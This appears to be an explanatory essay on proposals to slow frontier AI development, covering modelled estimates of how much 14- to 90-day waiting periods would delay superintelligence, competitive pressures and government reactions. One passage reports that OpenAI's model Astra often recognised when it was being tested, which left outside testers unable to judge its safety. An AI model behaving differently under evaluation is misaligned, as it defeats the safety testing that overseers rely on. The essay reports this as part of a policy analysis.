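The AI Futures Project estimates that the six-week delay will also change very little. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's researchers can continue to improve their methods while they wait. The estimate doesn't include the benefit of safety work done during those weeks, which could matter more than the extra days.

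A rule that applies to every new model would have a larger effect than a single delay. Amodei proposes that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help build its successors, and Anthropic will try a 14-day wait. Lifland calculates that a 14-day wait throughout the coming period of rapid progress would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and a 60-to-90-day wait by about two months. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that superintelligence would be delayed by 37 days with a 14-day wait and 126 days with a 60-day wait. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. The two analyses agree partly because they use the same group's forecasting model, so they don't independently confirm each other.

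Amodei argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day wait would provide about a third of a year.

Competition limits how far voluntary restraint can go. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) describes how OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. Outside testers then told the company they could not tell whether Astra was safe, partly because it often recognised when it was being tested, but OpenAI released it anyway. In 2025, the company had said it might relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar protections. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of occasional decisions by individual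 companies.

Several of Amodei's competitors, including the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind, supported his first call for a slowdown, in September 2026, but the two governments that matter most did not. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump rejected the idea and that the Chinese state newspaper Global Times described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. A norm among executives can help if all the leading companies follow it, but either government could undermine it by paying or ordering a company to go faster.

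Lifland thinks making superintelligent AI safe will require many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead over China. He wants the United States to pause AI research first, to gain time and show China it is serious, and then negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, he would have the United States resume development as slowly as it could without falling behind. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. Both want slower development, but a delay of a few months would be useful only if Amodei is right about how soon researchers can make AI safe.
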